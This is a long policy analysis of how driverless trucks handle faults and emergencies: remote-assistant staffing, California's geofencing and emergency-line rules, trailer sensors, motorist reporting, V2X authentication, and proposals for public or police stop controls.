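Aurora requires its specialists to have an ordinary American driver's licence, at least five years of driving history and a clean record. It does not require a commercial licence, although some of its specialists are former truck operators who hold one. An ordinary licence is probably enough for most questions about a lane closure. It is weaker preparation for deciding whether a truck with a smoking wheel should stop on the shoulder or try to reach the next exit, which depends on brakes, load and gradient. A truck company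 should have a commercially licensed driver on every shift for such cases.

The specialists are all employees in the United States, and work 12-hour day or night shifts on a rota of three or four days. Federal rules let a truck driver drive for at most 11 hours after ten hours of rest. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a specialist's 12 hours include breaks and a lot of waiting, but waiting for rare requests at four in the morning is also tiring. May Mobility, which runs shuttles, gives its staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes they work. Aurora described a fatigue programme and breaks away from the desk, but didn't say how often staff take them.

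Aurora screens applicants for drugs and alcohol, and told Markey that it tests staff when a manager has reasonable suspicion. Tesla and Waymo also test at random, as federal rules require carriers to do for drivers with commercial licences.

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote staff abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, with Philippine licences and training in local American road rules. Its most senior agents, a separate American team, handle collisions and calls from police. Markey's office objects that a foreign licence is no substitute for an American one. That concern seems fair when an agent has to answer a question about a school bus, though the office did not establish where the agent in the school-bus case worked or what licence that person held.

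Waymo gave the clearest numbers on staffing, although it treated its ratio of staff to vehicles as confidential. It wrote that it has about 70 agents on duty at any time and a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the agents as overseeing the fleet, but Waymo says they do not watch vehicles. They take the next request from a pool and return to the pool after answering it.

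Waymo's arrangement works while requests are short and arrive at different times. No one watches a vehicle unless it has requested help, so a trucking company that copied the arrangement would rarely catch a trailer fire by watching. Aurora did not say how many specialists it has. With a small fleet it could probably afford one for every few trucks, so a more useful figure would be how many it plans to have when it runs a thousand.

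### California's rules for remote staff

The emergency response part of California's rules has been in force since 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Companies must keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials, and the California DMV requires them to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds.

A truck at 65 mph covers just over half a mile in 30 seconds. The 30-second limit applies only to the response, and questions about which truck it is and who is calling come afterward. Tandon and colleagues point out that first responders make decisions in seconds, and that going through a remote assistant adds a step. The rule shortens that step but doesn't remove it. It is still much better than voicemail, and the limit is short enough that a company has to staff the line around the clock.

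The rules also call for a two-way voice device on each vehicle, so that an officer beside it can talk to the company. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* mentions no exception, but the statute exempts heavy trucks, so a fire crew at one will need a phone and a signal. The exemption is a mistake, or at least hard to justify, because few people at the scene can move a heavy truck and an officer therefore needs the company's help more. If a company fitted the device voluntarily, the officer would not have to read a telephone number off the truck's door at night. The line is for emergency officials, so the 30-second requirement does not cover a motorist who calls about a burning wheel.

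In California, a remote driver needs a state permit, a driving record free of certain violations, and a licence of the right class for the vehicle, with any required endorsements. For an articulated truck, that means a commercial licence. A remote assistant needs no permit, but the company must train its assistants and keep records of their driver's licences.

In April 2025, California DMV proposed issuing permits to both remote drivers and remote assistants, and described the role of a remote operator as critical. Developers objected, and in its final reasons the DMV accepted two of their arguments. The first is that an assistant does not drive or take over when the ADS fails, so the main purpose of an individual permit, closer oversight of driving records, does not apply. The second is that assistants come and go often, so a permit for each would be an unnecessary burden.

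The first argument is sound about driving records, since speeding tickets are a poor guide to whether someone can read a camera feed correctly. But the school-bus case suggests that an assistant's answer can decide whether a vehicle breaks the law, and the state has no direct check on whether an individual assistant is competent. The second argument, high turnover, is if anything a reason for more checking. A sensible compromise would be a standard test that every assistant must pass, set by the state and run by the companies, with questions on trucks for those who assist trucks.

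It may also be hard to tell who counts as a remote driver. California's definition covers anyone who can perform any part of the driving task. An agent who uses Waymo's tool to make a stopped car creep onto the shoulder at a chosen angle seems close to meeting it, even though the ADS is still running and Waymo calls the tool an additional safeguard. If truck companies adopt similar tools, the state will have to decide whether their users need a commercial licence.

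### When many vehicles need help together

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit a large part of San Francisco and put out its traffic signals. California Insider reports that Waymo's cars blocked intersections, and Tandon and colleagues report that drivers had to swerve round vehicles that had stopped in place.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the requests came in a burst that staff could not clear quickly. The backlog left some cars waiting and added to the congestion. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and would revise them.

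A check that makes sense for one car at one odd junction became a bottleneck when hundreds of cars needed it at once, even though no individual car had malfunctioned. The cars had no way to allow for the queue they were joining. The company presumably had enough staff for ordinary days.

Because trucks run fixed routes, they are more likely to need remote help at the same time. A crash that closes Interstate 45 affects every truck between Dallas and Houston. If 40 of them reach the closure within a few minutes, and four specialists spend two minutes on each, the last truck waits nearly 20 minutes. Under Aurora's design, trucks that got no answer would pull off the road, and dozens could end up on the shoulder near the crash, where fire engines need to pass.

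Zoox tracks its remote staff's workload in real time and, when it gets too high, brings in more people, moves work to another centre or puts fewer robotaxis on the road. A truck company could likewise hold trucks at the depot when a motorway closes, and freight is easier to delay than passengers.

It could also let one specialist give a single answer for all the trucks at a closure, instead of handling each truck's request separately. That would clear the queue in minutes, but if the specialist had misread the closure, forty trucks would act on the mistake. The company would do better to send one truck through and watch what happens before releasing the others.

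## What happens when a motorist sees a fault the truck has missed

A truck contacts its remote staff only about problems its software has detected. A motorist in the next lane may have a much better view of the trailer, and can see a door swinging open or smoke from a wheel that the truck's sensors may miss.

### What a truck can notice about its trailer

A tractor may pull a different trailer on every trip, often one that belongs to a customer or a leasing company. Torc puts all its automation hardware on the tractor, so a crew can unhook the trailer without worrying about the ADS. The truck can therefore pull almost any trailer, but what it can detect about that trailer depends on the equipment the owner fitted.

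Nearly every American trailer has wheel-speed sensors on at least one axle, because federal rules have required anti-lock brakes on new trailers since 1998. However, the tractor normally receives only a signal that the anti-lock system itself has failed. American law requires tyre-pressure monitoring on new cars but not on heavy trucks and trailers, partly because tractors and trailers lack a common protocol for exchanging the data, according to ABI Research's *They See Me Rollin’, They Lovin’*.

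A consultant to a maker of tyre-inflation systems told Heavy Duty Trucking that about 40% of trailers had tyre monitoring or inflation devices. That figure is old, and the share has probably grown. But the 40% includes devices that pump air into a leaking tyre without necessarily reporting the leak.

| Fault | What the tractor might register | Trailer sensor that could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel fire | Little at first; perhaps smoke on a rear-facing camera in daylight | Wheel-end temperature sensor; brake sensor that detects dragging |
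| Burst trailer tyre | Perhaps a jolt or extra drag | Tyre-pressure sensor |
| Shifting cargo | A lean or a change in handling, if the load is heavy | Cargo camera or suspension load sensor |
| Open door | Nothing, unless the door swings into a camera's view | Door sensor |
| Dead lights | Perhaps a change in electrical current | Light-out sensor |

Trailer buyers can already get most of these sensors. FleetOwner describes products that monitor doors, brakes, lights, wheel heat and tyre pressure. The wheel-heat sensor sends its warning to the driver and the fleet's service manager. On a driverless truck only the manager would receive it, and he may work for the trailer's owner and have no contact with the truck's control room. In FleetOwner's *Smart trailers*, a speaker named Bader predicts that autonomous vehicle developers will learn how to bring trailer data into their systems, which suggests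 that many have yet to do so.

The two published blowout tests do not show whether a truck would notice a burst tyre on its trailer. Beuse does not identify the tyre that burst in Aurora's demonstration. Kodiak drove a tractor and trailer over a puncture rig and burst a steer tyre, one of the two at the front of the tractor. A steer tyre blowout disturbs the steering at once, so it is probably the easiest for software to detect. Most trailer wheels are in pairs, and when one tyre of a pair bursts, the other takes its load. The trailer may run almost normally for a while, but the overloaded tyre heats up and can burst or catch fire.

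Human drivers also miss burst trailer tyres, though they have more ways to notice them. Dustin Lancy of the tyre maker Goodyear says in FreightWaves' *When the rubber meets the road, how will autonomous trucks handle blowouts?* that the driver can usually feel that something is wrong, and that without a driver "you have nothing to sense anything". Goodyear benefits when fleets buy tyre monitoring, and his second claim is too strong for a tractor with its own sensors, though it is closer to the truth for an ordinary trailer.

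A truck can detect a hard knock to the trailer more easily than a wheel bearing that slowly overheats. In Aurora's *Detecting and responding to a sideswipe*, a car hit the left side of a trailer at more than 65 mph on the route between Fort Worth and El Paso. The ADS recognised the collision immediately, and the operator on board took control and pulled over. The software had been tracking the car and had already planned to move onto the shoulder, whereas it would have no such warning of a bearing fault.

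### The checks a driver makes and what replaces them

Federal rules require a truck driver to be satisfied before a trip that the brakes, lights, tyres, wheels and coupling are in good order. Under 49 CFR 392.9 he must also make sure that the cargo is secure and the doors are fastened. He must check the cargo and its straps again within the first 50 miles, and after that whenever his duty status changes, or after three hours or 150 miles of driving, whichever comes first. At 65 mph he covers 150 miles in about two hours and 18 minutes.

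The rule exempts drivers who have been ordered not to open a sealed trailer, and those whose cargo is loaded in a way that makes inspection impracticable. Many box trailers travel sealed, so on those trips a human driver would not notice a shifted load inside either. The checks matter most on flatbeds, where straps work loose. A driver who gets out to tighten a strap also walks past the tyres and may smell a hot brake.

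On driverless trucks, the carrier's staff replace the driver's pre-trip check with a no-defect inspection designed by the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA). The standard has ten sections on the vehicle and one on securing the cargo (CVSA, 2023). Inspectors take a 40-hour classroom and hands-on course, then pass a written and a practical exam. An inspection takes about 40 minutes, according to FreightWaves' *Robot trucks get their own safety inspection treatment*.

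CVSA (2025) describes the next steps, which its board approved in May 2025 as Operational Policy 20. Staff upload the inspection result to a shared database before the truck uses a public road. As the truck nears a weigh station, it signals that its ADS is engaged. The station's screening system then retrieves the inspection, and the truck may drive past. If the truck sends no signal, officers assume that a human is driving and apply the normal rules. The result is valid for 24 hours, after which the truck loses the right to drive past.

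A truck running nonstop at 65 mph would cover 1,560 miles in those 24 hours. Aurora's route from Fort Worth to Phoenix is about 1,000 miles, so a truck could make the whole trip on one inspection. A human driver with an unsealed load would have to check the load about seven times. The CVSA inspection is probably better than a driver's own pre-trip check at finding faults that exist at departure, but it can't catch later damage, such as a nail in a tyre at mile 30. Trucks that bypass weigh stations also lose a chance for someone to notice such damage.

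CVSA's inspection will also need many more inspectors. CVSA had certified 68 by June 2025. Inspecting 200 trucks once a day, at 40 minutes each, would take about 133 hours, which would occupy 17 inspectors for a whole eight-hour shift.

The programme is an association's policy, not a federal regulation. When CVSA announced it in 2022, it wrote that the programme waived no existing rule until the system for sending results to police was ready. Policy 20 describes such a system, but CVSA cannot amend federal regulations. FMCSA has studied the subject, including in *Automated Commercial Motor Vehicle Inspection Demonstrations and Evaluations* (2025), but does not appear to have issued a rule on who checks the straps at mile 50 when there is no driver. A carrier hauling flatbed loads without a driver would be wise to get an answer in writing before it starts.

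### How a motorist can report a fault

A motorist will probably try the horn and headlights first. No operator seems to have claimed publicly that its ADS treats honking or flashing as a warning about the truck itself. The first responder plans from Kodiak and Bot Auto cover emergency vehicles but do not mention other motorists' signals. This omission is only weak evidence that the trucks don't respond to them, because the companies wrote the plans for police and fire crews, and the trucks may do more than the plans describe.

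Bot Auto's trucks may already have the hardware to detect a horn, since the company says its sensors can recognise sirens. A horn is too vague to justify pulling over each time. But if a car stays alongside for ten seconds, honking and flashing its lights, and nothing in the truck's own driving explains it, the ADS could prompt a remote assistant to check the cameras. A false alarm would take a few seconds of the assistant's time.

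CB radio would give better information, but it reaches only a few miles, so a control room in another city would need a receiver on the truck to relay messages. That is not technically hard, and speech recognition could pick out messages that seem to be about a driverless truck. No operator appears to have said publicly that it monitors CB.

A motorist who wants to call the company directly first has to find its number. Torc displays a telephone number and a QR code on both sides of the tractor, while Kodiak puts both on stickers in the cab windows. A motorist beside a burning trailer wheel is about fifty feet too far back to read them. She has to pull up alongside the cab and read small type while driving, and unless she has a passenger, she cannot scan the code or safely dial by hand. The first name she sees may be the trailer owner's, and the owner may not know where the trailer is that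 day.

The companies also intend these lines for officials, which is why Kodiak asks for a badge number. Gatik, which runs driverless box trucks, calls its number a "First Responder Information Line". Bot Auto has a 24-hour number for emergency responders and a separate one for general inquiries, for which it states no hours. A motorist who got through to Kodiak or Gatik could probably report the fire, since staff would be unlikely to hang up on a report of a burning truck. But none of these companies has published a procedure for such a call.

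Two documents come closer to giving passing drivers a number for reporting a truck on fire, but neither does so. Kodiak's plan asks readers to notify the Command Center if a truck seems to be driving outside its permitted conditions, though those readers are mostly police and firefighters. Nuro, which does not run heavy trucks, lists a "community line" for people who want training or other information.

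The motorist's remaining option is to call 911, which is the right choice for a fire because the dispatcher can send the fire engine the truck will need anyway. The motorist can dial by voice and doesn't need to read anything off the truck. However, the dispatcher may then have trouble reaching the truck's operator. Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Texas Automated Vehicle Recognition Guide for First Responders* (2025) refers first responders to a separate contact sheet with the operators' emergency numbers, and notes that some operators had not supplied theirs. If the dispatcher cannot reach the company, a patrol car can still catch up with the truck and stop it with its lights, but that could take many minutes.

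### The burning wheel, step by step

This example assumes that a passenger in the car makes the call, the company answers, and the truck has a shoulder to stop on. All the times below are also assumptions, since no operator has published actual figures.

| Step | Assumed time | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Find the number and dial | 60 seconds | 1.08 miles |
| Wait for an answer | 30 seconds | 0.54 mile |
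| Remote staff check the report | 60 seconds | 1.08 miles |
| Truck pulls over | 60 seconds | 1.08 miles |
| Total | 3.5 minutes | 3.8 miles |

A human driver who looks in the mirror and reacts within 15 seconds has travelled about 0.27 mile by then. He also needs a minute to pull over, which brings his total to 1.35 miles, compared with 3.8 for the driverless truck. Both totals are slightly too high, because a truck slows down as it pulls over. The gap of about 2.4 miles comes entirely from the telephone call and the check.

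If the truck keeps driving, a fire can spread to the load, and a wheel with a failing bearing can come off and hit another vehicle.

The time the truck takes to pull over depends mostly on the road, so there is little to gain there. Answering the call in 10 seconds instead of 30 would save about a third of a mile. Making the phone number easier to find could save more. If the number were large enough to read from the next lane and appeared on the trailer as well as the tractor, finding it might take 20 seconds, and the truck would travel 0.7 mile less. Even though the trailer's ownership changes, the inspector who clears it before departure could hang a sign on it at the same time.

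The most time can be saved on the remote check. Quimby reported in 2022 that Torc's control room watched its trucks constantly, but that helps little if the cameras cannot see the wheel. If remote staff can neither confirm nor rule out the fire, checking does not justify driving the truck another mile.

Staff could instead tell the truck to slow down and head for the next safe shoulder as soon as a caller gives a plausible report, then ask their questions while it does so. This saves up to a minute. If the report proves false, staff can cancel the instruction, and the company loses a minute or two. If the caller also finds the number in 20 seconds and staff answer in 10, the total falls to 90 seconds and 1.6 miles, about a quarter of a mile more than for the human driver. Somebody could abuse this policy with false reports, but a caller who can only get a truck to pull over has less power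 than one with a stop button, and the company can record the call.

A wheel-end temperature alarm on the trailer that went straight to the ADS would work better than any of this. It would not depend on a motorist, a phone call or a check, it might sound before there were any flames, and it would work when no motorist was there to notice. Companies should fit heat and tyre-pressure sensors to every trailer that a driverless truck pulls, even though they could then no longer hook up to whatever trailer a customer had ready. Until then, some companies have a cruder substitute in a vehicle that follows the truck. Gatik's testing sometimes includes a chase vehicle directly behind the truck, and Torc's support staff may follow in an escort vehicle. A person in either can see the back of the trailer, but paying someone to follow each truck cancels the saving on a driver's wages.

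### Where truckers, operators and safety groups stand

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents small-business truckers, sees possible benefits in self-driving trucks but questions their safety and their effect on jobs, according to its magazine, Land Line. Its main campaign in 2026 was against letting driverless trucks use cab beacons instead of warning triangles. OOIDA told its members that fleets wanted the exemption "to remove human operators from trucks", and hundreds of truck drivers had responded to its call by early May. Drivers also leave the cab to look after the trailer, which is arguably a more important job than setting out triangles but has had less attention in the dispute.

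Operators and their allies argue that better inspection makes up for the missing driver. In FleetOwner's *CVSA approves new inspection regime for autonomous trucks*, Rodrigues, an industry supporter, contrasts random roadside checks with a programme that inspects every truck at least once every 24 hours. Kodiak told Heavy Duty Trucking that it was the first company to try the new procedure. The American Trucking Associations, the main lobby for trucking companies, backed it. An inspector can find worn brakes and bald tyres in the yard, but inspection does not help when a bearing fails 200 miles into a trip.

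Makers of trailer equipment are more demanding. According to Trailer-Body Builders' *Smart trailers* (2025), a panel at an event held by the suspension maker Hendrickson concluded that driverless trucks face unacceptable risks when they pull trailers without good sensor data. The panellists work in telematics and fleet management, so many of them would profit from more sensors, but they are right about wheel fires for the reasons above.

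CVSA accepts trucks without drivers if they pass its inspection and respond when an officer tries to pull them over. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of consumer groups and insurers, has argued for federal rules requiring a licensed, qualified driver behind the wheel of heavy automated trucks. That would solve the problem of the unseen wheel fire, but also remove most of the commercial reason for building the trucks. Operators who want to show that a driver is unnecessary could start by publishing how many calls they get from the public about their trucks, how quickly staff answer, and how far each truck travels before it stops.

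## Electronic orders from authorities, and how to tell a genuine order from a false one

A motorist who reports a truck's burning wheel can only ask the company to act, but in California a 911 dispatcher can instruct it to, because state law counts dispatchers as emergency response officials. The dispatcher can call the company's emergency line and tell staff to immobilise the truck, and can also send an electronic order that clears all of the company's driverless vehicles out of an area. Both powers depend on the company being able to tell a real dispatcher from an impostor.

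### California's emergency geofencing message

California created an electronic order called an emergency geofencing message in Vehicle Code section 38751, which took effect on 1 July 2026. According to FindLaw's copy, the statute defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services.

An agency that wants to send these messages first notifies the company, which has 30 business days to explain how officials can reach it. To clear an area, an official then sends the company the area's location and an initial duration for the closure. The location can be a street address, a junction, map coordinates or any other customary description. The statute requires only a commonly available means of communication, so an email or a text message might be enough. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the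 company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The closure ends when the stated time runs out, unless an official extends it.

The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, and the statute sets no deadline for the vehicles to leave. A truck at 65 mph covers about 2.2 miles in two minutes, so a truck two miles from a fire could reach it before the company had to instruct it. Once instructed, a robotaxi can turn at the next corner, but a truck on a rural interstate may have to travel several miles to the next exit. Coordinates also work better for city streets than for interstates, where a single point may not show which direction is closed. A standard form giving the road, the direction and the last open exit would help.

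The statute exempts heavy commercial vehicles from several duties, but not from the duty to obey geofencing messages. The testing rules that California DMV adopted in 2026 require companies to certify that they will obey these messages only for vehicles under 10,001 pounds, so truck companies must obey the messages without having certified that they will. The general grounds for suspending a testing permit include breaches of section 38750 and of the rules, but they do not mention section 38751. To suspend a truck company's permit for ignoring a message, the DMV would probably have to argue that ignoring it created an unreasonable risk. Adding trucks to the certification would be simpler. The rules do require truck companies to explain how their trucks will operate when an emergency forces a detour.

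The first draft of the rules was stricter. California DMV (2025) proposed banning driverless vehicles from a closed area until the agency that had closed it allowed travel to resume. The DMV dropped this proposal in December 2025 after stakeholders objected that the draft went beyond the statute, according to its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. The DMV also cut its definitions of an emergency and of the message back to the statutory wording.

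Public agencies wanted part of this too, although it looks like a concession to industry and companies may well have asked for it. San Francisco's transport agency, together with the city's police and fire departments, argued in a letter to the DMV (SFMTA, 2025) that having to reopen each area would take up dispatchers' time, whereas a message with a set duration lapses by itself. The drawback is that a closure can lapse while the fire is still burning if a busy dispatcher forgets to extend it. Companies could guard against this by calling the agency a few minutes before the time runs out.

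The other change favours the companies more clearly. The draft barred vehicles from the area, but the final text requires the company only to issue a direction, so a truck that enters anyway does not necessarily put the company in breach. California DMV described a stricter rule in its April 2026 announcement, which said that vehicles inside a closed area must leave, that no others may enter, and that violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension.

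### What has happened since July 2026

Nobody appears to have publicly reported an official sending an emergency geofencing message since the law took effect. The first obvious occasion to send one came three days later, when San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks left robotaxis stalled in traffic lanes, some with flat batteries. The law was probably too new to help, because a company that received an agency's first notice on 1 July had until about mid-August to supply the details.

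The city closed an area on the northern waterfront to robotaxis in October for the Fleet Week naval celebrations. CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week* reports that the limits applied from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. for three days. Officials based them on lessons from the Fourth of July, according to KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?*. The festival was planned months ahead and was not a sudden, unexpected occurrence, so this was a different kind of geofence and did not test the two-minute limit.

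Other incidents suggest that the harder problem is reaching the company at all. CBS News reports that during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, city officials could not reach Waymo until Mayor Daniel Lurie telephoned personally. A Waymo manager later accepted full responsibility for the communication gaps. Firefighters can scan a code on a Waymo car to report that it is in their way, but Mariano Elias of the city's fire department told ABC7 San Francisco (*SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026) that this sometimes works and sometimes doesn't.

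The highway patrol had not communicated with Waymo about the robotaxi that tried to pass the patrol's rolling roadblock on Interstate 280, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. A geofencing message would have worked poorly anyway, because the roadblock was moving and the officers needed the car to stay behind them.

The DMV's freeway ban on Waymo was much slower than a geofencing message but far broader. Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide the same day, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). A company can evidently take its whole fleet off one kind of road within hours when a regulator insists.

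San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan is working on a fee to recover the city's costs when a driverless vehicle impedes an emergency response or causes a false emergency report. A new state law, SB 1246, will allow local penalties from July 2028 when a robotaxi blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. It will also require companies to tell local authorities where their vehicles are during a system-wide failure. Freight companies should have the same duty, because a stranded truck is harder to move than a robotaxi.

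### Radio messages between the road and the vehicle

A geofencing message goes through the company's office. Vehicles can also receive messages directly from a police car or a roadside transmitter, by short-range radio. Engineers call this V2X, for "vehicle to everything". The American standard defines a set of messages, of which these matter most to a truck:

| Message | Who sends it | What it contains |
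|---|---|---|
| Basic Safety Message | Any equipped vehicle, about ten times a second | Position, speed, heading and braking; a police car or fire engine can add that its lights or siren are on |
| Emergency Vehicle Alert | Police, fire and ambulance vehicles | A warning that the vehicle is responding to an incident |
| Road Safety Message and Traveler Information Message | Roadside transmitters and road crews | Closed lanes, road works, speed limits and hazards |
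| Signal Phase and Timing | Traffic lights | Current colour and time to the next change |

These messages give information, not commands, so a truck that receives an emergency alert still has to decide whether to slow, change lanes or stop. Because radio does not need a clear view, a truck could detect a patrol car hidden behind its own trailer or a crash around a bend. The range is roughly 1,000 feet in good conditions, which gives a truck at 65 mph about ten seconds' notice.

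Digital signatures let the receiver check who sent a message. Each transmitter holds a secret key, and a certificate from a trusted authority links that key to a list of permissions. The transmitter uses the key to compute a signature from the message and the time, so any change to the message makes the signature invalid. The truck checks that the signature matches, that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts, that the message is recent, and that this sender may send this kind of message. An ordinary car could therefore send its own position but not pass as an ambulance.

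A message can carry a valid signature and still be false. A crew may leave the transmitter running after packing up road works, or a thief may take a patrol car with the radio still in it. The authority can revoke a stolen device's certificate, but only after someone reports the theft. A truck should therefore slow down in response to a signed message alone, but require confirmation from its own sensors or its staff before it does anything riskier, such as crossing into an oncoming lane.

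For now, very few trucks would receive such a message. In 2024 the US Department of Transportation published a plan to have the radio on 20% of the National Highway System, which covers interstates and other major roads, by 2028 and on all of it by 2036. This implies that coverage was well below 20% at the time. The department also gave about $60 million in 2024 to projects in Arizona, Texas and Utah. The Federal Communications Commission required users of the older radio standard to stop using it within two years, so some roadside equipment needs replacing before it has served many vehicles.

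American car makers have not fitted the radio widely. Europe is somewhat ahead, as Volkswagen has built it into several models since 2019. Kodiak's published list of sensors does not include the radio, though Kodiak might not count a radio as a sensor.

Mobile networks are a cheaper option. Road agencies can publish planned closures in a common data format, and commercial services can relay the positions of emergency vehicles to passing cars over the internet. A trucking company can use both today on its main routes, but its trucks would lose them wherever the mobile signal drops, and a direct radio link would be most useful in those places.

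### Impostors, altered signs, pranks and thieves

Most orders given on the road come with no proof that they are genuine. Anyone can buy flashing lights, put on a reflective vest or move a cone. Human drivers obey such signals because most people who give them are genuine and because impersonating an officer is a crime. Drivers also notice when something is odd. Police often advise a driver who doubts that an unmarked car is a real police car to slow down, switch on the hazard lights, call 911 and continue to a well-lit place.

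A truck company can do much the same. The truck pulls over for the lights, and control room staff see the request and ask the local dispatch centre whether it has an officer there. Dispatchers can usually answer, because officers normally report a stop by radio. The truck stays locked in the meantime. It is sensible to check after the stop because an impostor gains little from a stationary truck unless staff then read out a lockbox code, unlock the cab or send the truck somewhere else.

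Kodiak may ask callers for a badge number, but an impostor can invent one or copy one from a real badge. Staff should hang up and call the agency on a number they already have. California's geofencing law makes verification easier because every agency has to contact the company before it sends its first message. The company can use that first contact to confirm who the officials are and give them a login or a code. The statute doesn't require this check, so a company that accepts any email with a fire department's name on it would still comply.

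| How the order arrives | What the company can check | What the truck can do during the check |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing lights | Whether the dispatch centre has an officer there | Pull over and stay locked |
| Telephone call | Whether the agency confirms it when staff ring back | Slow down and head for a shoulder; staff give out no codes |
| Geofencing message | Whether the sender is one the agency registered | Avoid the area |
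| Signed radio message | The signature and the sender's permissions | Slow down |
| Sign or cones | The road agency's list of works, and what other traffic is doing | Treat the lane as closed |

Cargo thieves have the clearest motive to fake an order. CargoNet, which collects theft reports for the industry, counted 3,625 cargo thefts in the United States and Canada in 2024. Thieves mostly take parked trailers or trick a carrier into handing over a load, and rarely stop a moving truck. Stopping a driverless truck might be more tempting, because nobody aboard can resist or drive away. However, no driver is put in danger, and the truck films the thieves from several angles and reports its position, though police in west Texas may need half an hour to arrive. The overall effect on theft is hard to judge until there are more of these trucks, but a good lock on the trailer would matter more than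 software that tries to tell a real police car from a false one.

People also interfere with vehicles and road signs as a prank or a protest. In 2023, activists in San Francisco repeatedly immobilised robotaxis in protest, without damaging them. In 2009, somebody changed an electronic sign in Austin to warn of zombies, which drivers could recognise as a joke. A false lane closure is more plausible and harder for a truck to rule out. Waymo's drives into closed lanes show the danger of software that gives real cones too little weight. If a sign shows a closure that is not on the road agency's list, the truck should treat the closure as real and contact its staff, since avoiding an open lane does very little harm.

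Researchers have also deliberately fooled driving software. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues reported in 2018 that a sign-reading program mistook altered stop signs for speed-limit signs in about 85% of video frames filmed from a moving car. In 2019, Yulong Cao and colleagues used recorded data and simulation to attack the laser-based detection of an open-source driving system. In about 75% of attempts, the system detected an obstacle that was not there.

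Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on sign recognition in commercial cars. They reported in 2025 that some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but that overall success was much lower than earlier papers implied, partly because some cars keep a sign in memory after it leaves the camera's view. None of these studies tested a driverless truck, which combines several kinds of sensor and usually has a map of its route. A thief with a lamp on his dashboard is probably a more realistic threat than a laboratory attack, which would cost much more.

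### A stop control that anyone could use

If officials can stop a truck through the company, a motorist who sees one of its wheels on fire might reasonably want to do the same. The proposal is a public stop control, such as a phone number or app, that stops a truck when someone enters its number. Escalators and petrol stations already have emergency stop buttons that anyone can press.

Trains are a closer comparison. On many modern trains, a passenger who pulls the alarm alerts the driver, who knows the line and can delay the stop until the train is out of a tunnel.

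The main difficulty with a public control is false alarms, which include pranks, honest mistakes and steam that looks like smoke. In an invented example, a fleet receives 20 genuine alarms and 100 false ones in a year. If its trucks stop for every alarm, 20 of the 120 stops, or about 17%, are for genuine alarms.

Now suppose that a remote assistant checks each alarm first and rejects 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the genuine ones. Ten false alarms and 19 genuine ones get through, so the fleet makes 29 stops, about 66% of them for genuine alarms. The check prevents 90 needless stops, but one truck with a real fault keeps driving.

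Both results depend heavily on the assumptions. If pranksters raise the number of false alarms to 1,000, 100 of them pass the check and the share of genuine stops falls back to 16%. If the cameras cannot see the trailer's wheels and staff reject half of the genuine alarms, the share is still 50%, but ten trucks with real faults keep driving. The share of genuine stops is a poor measure on its own because it leaves out the genuine alarms, including fires, that staff rejected.

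A better test is to compare the harm from 90 needless stops with the harm from one missed fire. Spicer and colleagues estimated in 2021 that crashes involving disabled vehicles kill about 566 people a year in the United States. But nobody seems to have counted how many vehicles stop without being hit, so the risk of a single stop is unknown. The following figures are also invented.

Suppose that one in every 10,000 needless stops on a good shoulder injures somebody, and that one in every 50 missed wheel fires does. Ninety needless stops would then cause 0.009 injuries on average and one missed fire would cause 0.02, so checking first would do more harm than stopping for everyone. If the trucks stopped in a live lane instead, and one in 500 of those stops injured somebody, the 90 stops would cause 0.18 injuries, nine times as many as the missed fire.

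Where the truck stops matters more than how well staff filter the calls, which supports having the truck start to pull over while staff check the report. No member of the public should be able to make the truck stop in its lane. Staff need that power for rare cases, and California's testing rules, which cover trucks, require every remote assistant to be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path. A company whose staff can only advise would therefore not qualify for a driverless permit there.

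A public alarm also needs some protection against abuse. The company can check that the truck is where the caller says it is, and ignore a phone number that has sent several false reports. It shouldn't require reports from two callers, because late at night there may be only one other car on the road.

### Police proposals to halt vehicles from a distance

Police forces have wanted a way to stop vehicles remotely since long before driverless trucks, mainly to end car chases. In January 2014 Statewatch, a civil-liberties group based in London, published the work programme of ENLETS, a European network of police technology specialists. The programme included a project to develop a device, built into cars, that would let officers stop them remotely. Press reports described a plan to have the device in all new cars in Europe by the end of the decade, but the European Union never made the plan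 law.

Statewatch objected that nobody had shown a need for the device or explained how police would be held accountable for using it. David Davis, a British Conservative MP, asked who would be liable if one went off by accident in a car travelling at 70 mph with a truck behind it. His question applies even more strongly when the truck is the vehicle that stops. In 2015 the writer Cory Doctorow objected more broadly that a car designed to put police commands above its owner's would also follow commands from anyone who could pass for the police, and that governments with worse laws would buy the same car.

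In the United States a limited version has existed since 2009. General Motors' OnStar service can gradually cut a stolen car's engine power at police request, after the owner reports the theft and officers confirm that conditions are safe. The driver can still steer and brake, and owners can opt out. This answers several of the objections, because police need a theft report and must go through a company that can refuse.

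Opponents in Congress use "kill switch" to describe a 2021 law that directs NHTSA to require technology in new cars that detects impaired drivers and can stop them driving. The law does not give police access to that technology. Critics reply that once a car can disable itself, giving police a way to trigger that function would be a small step. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns the driver's freedom, so it does not apply to a freight truck with an empty cab.

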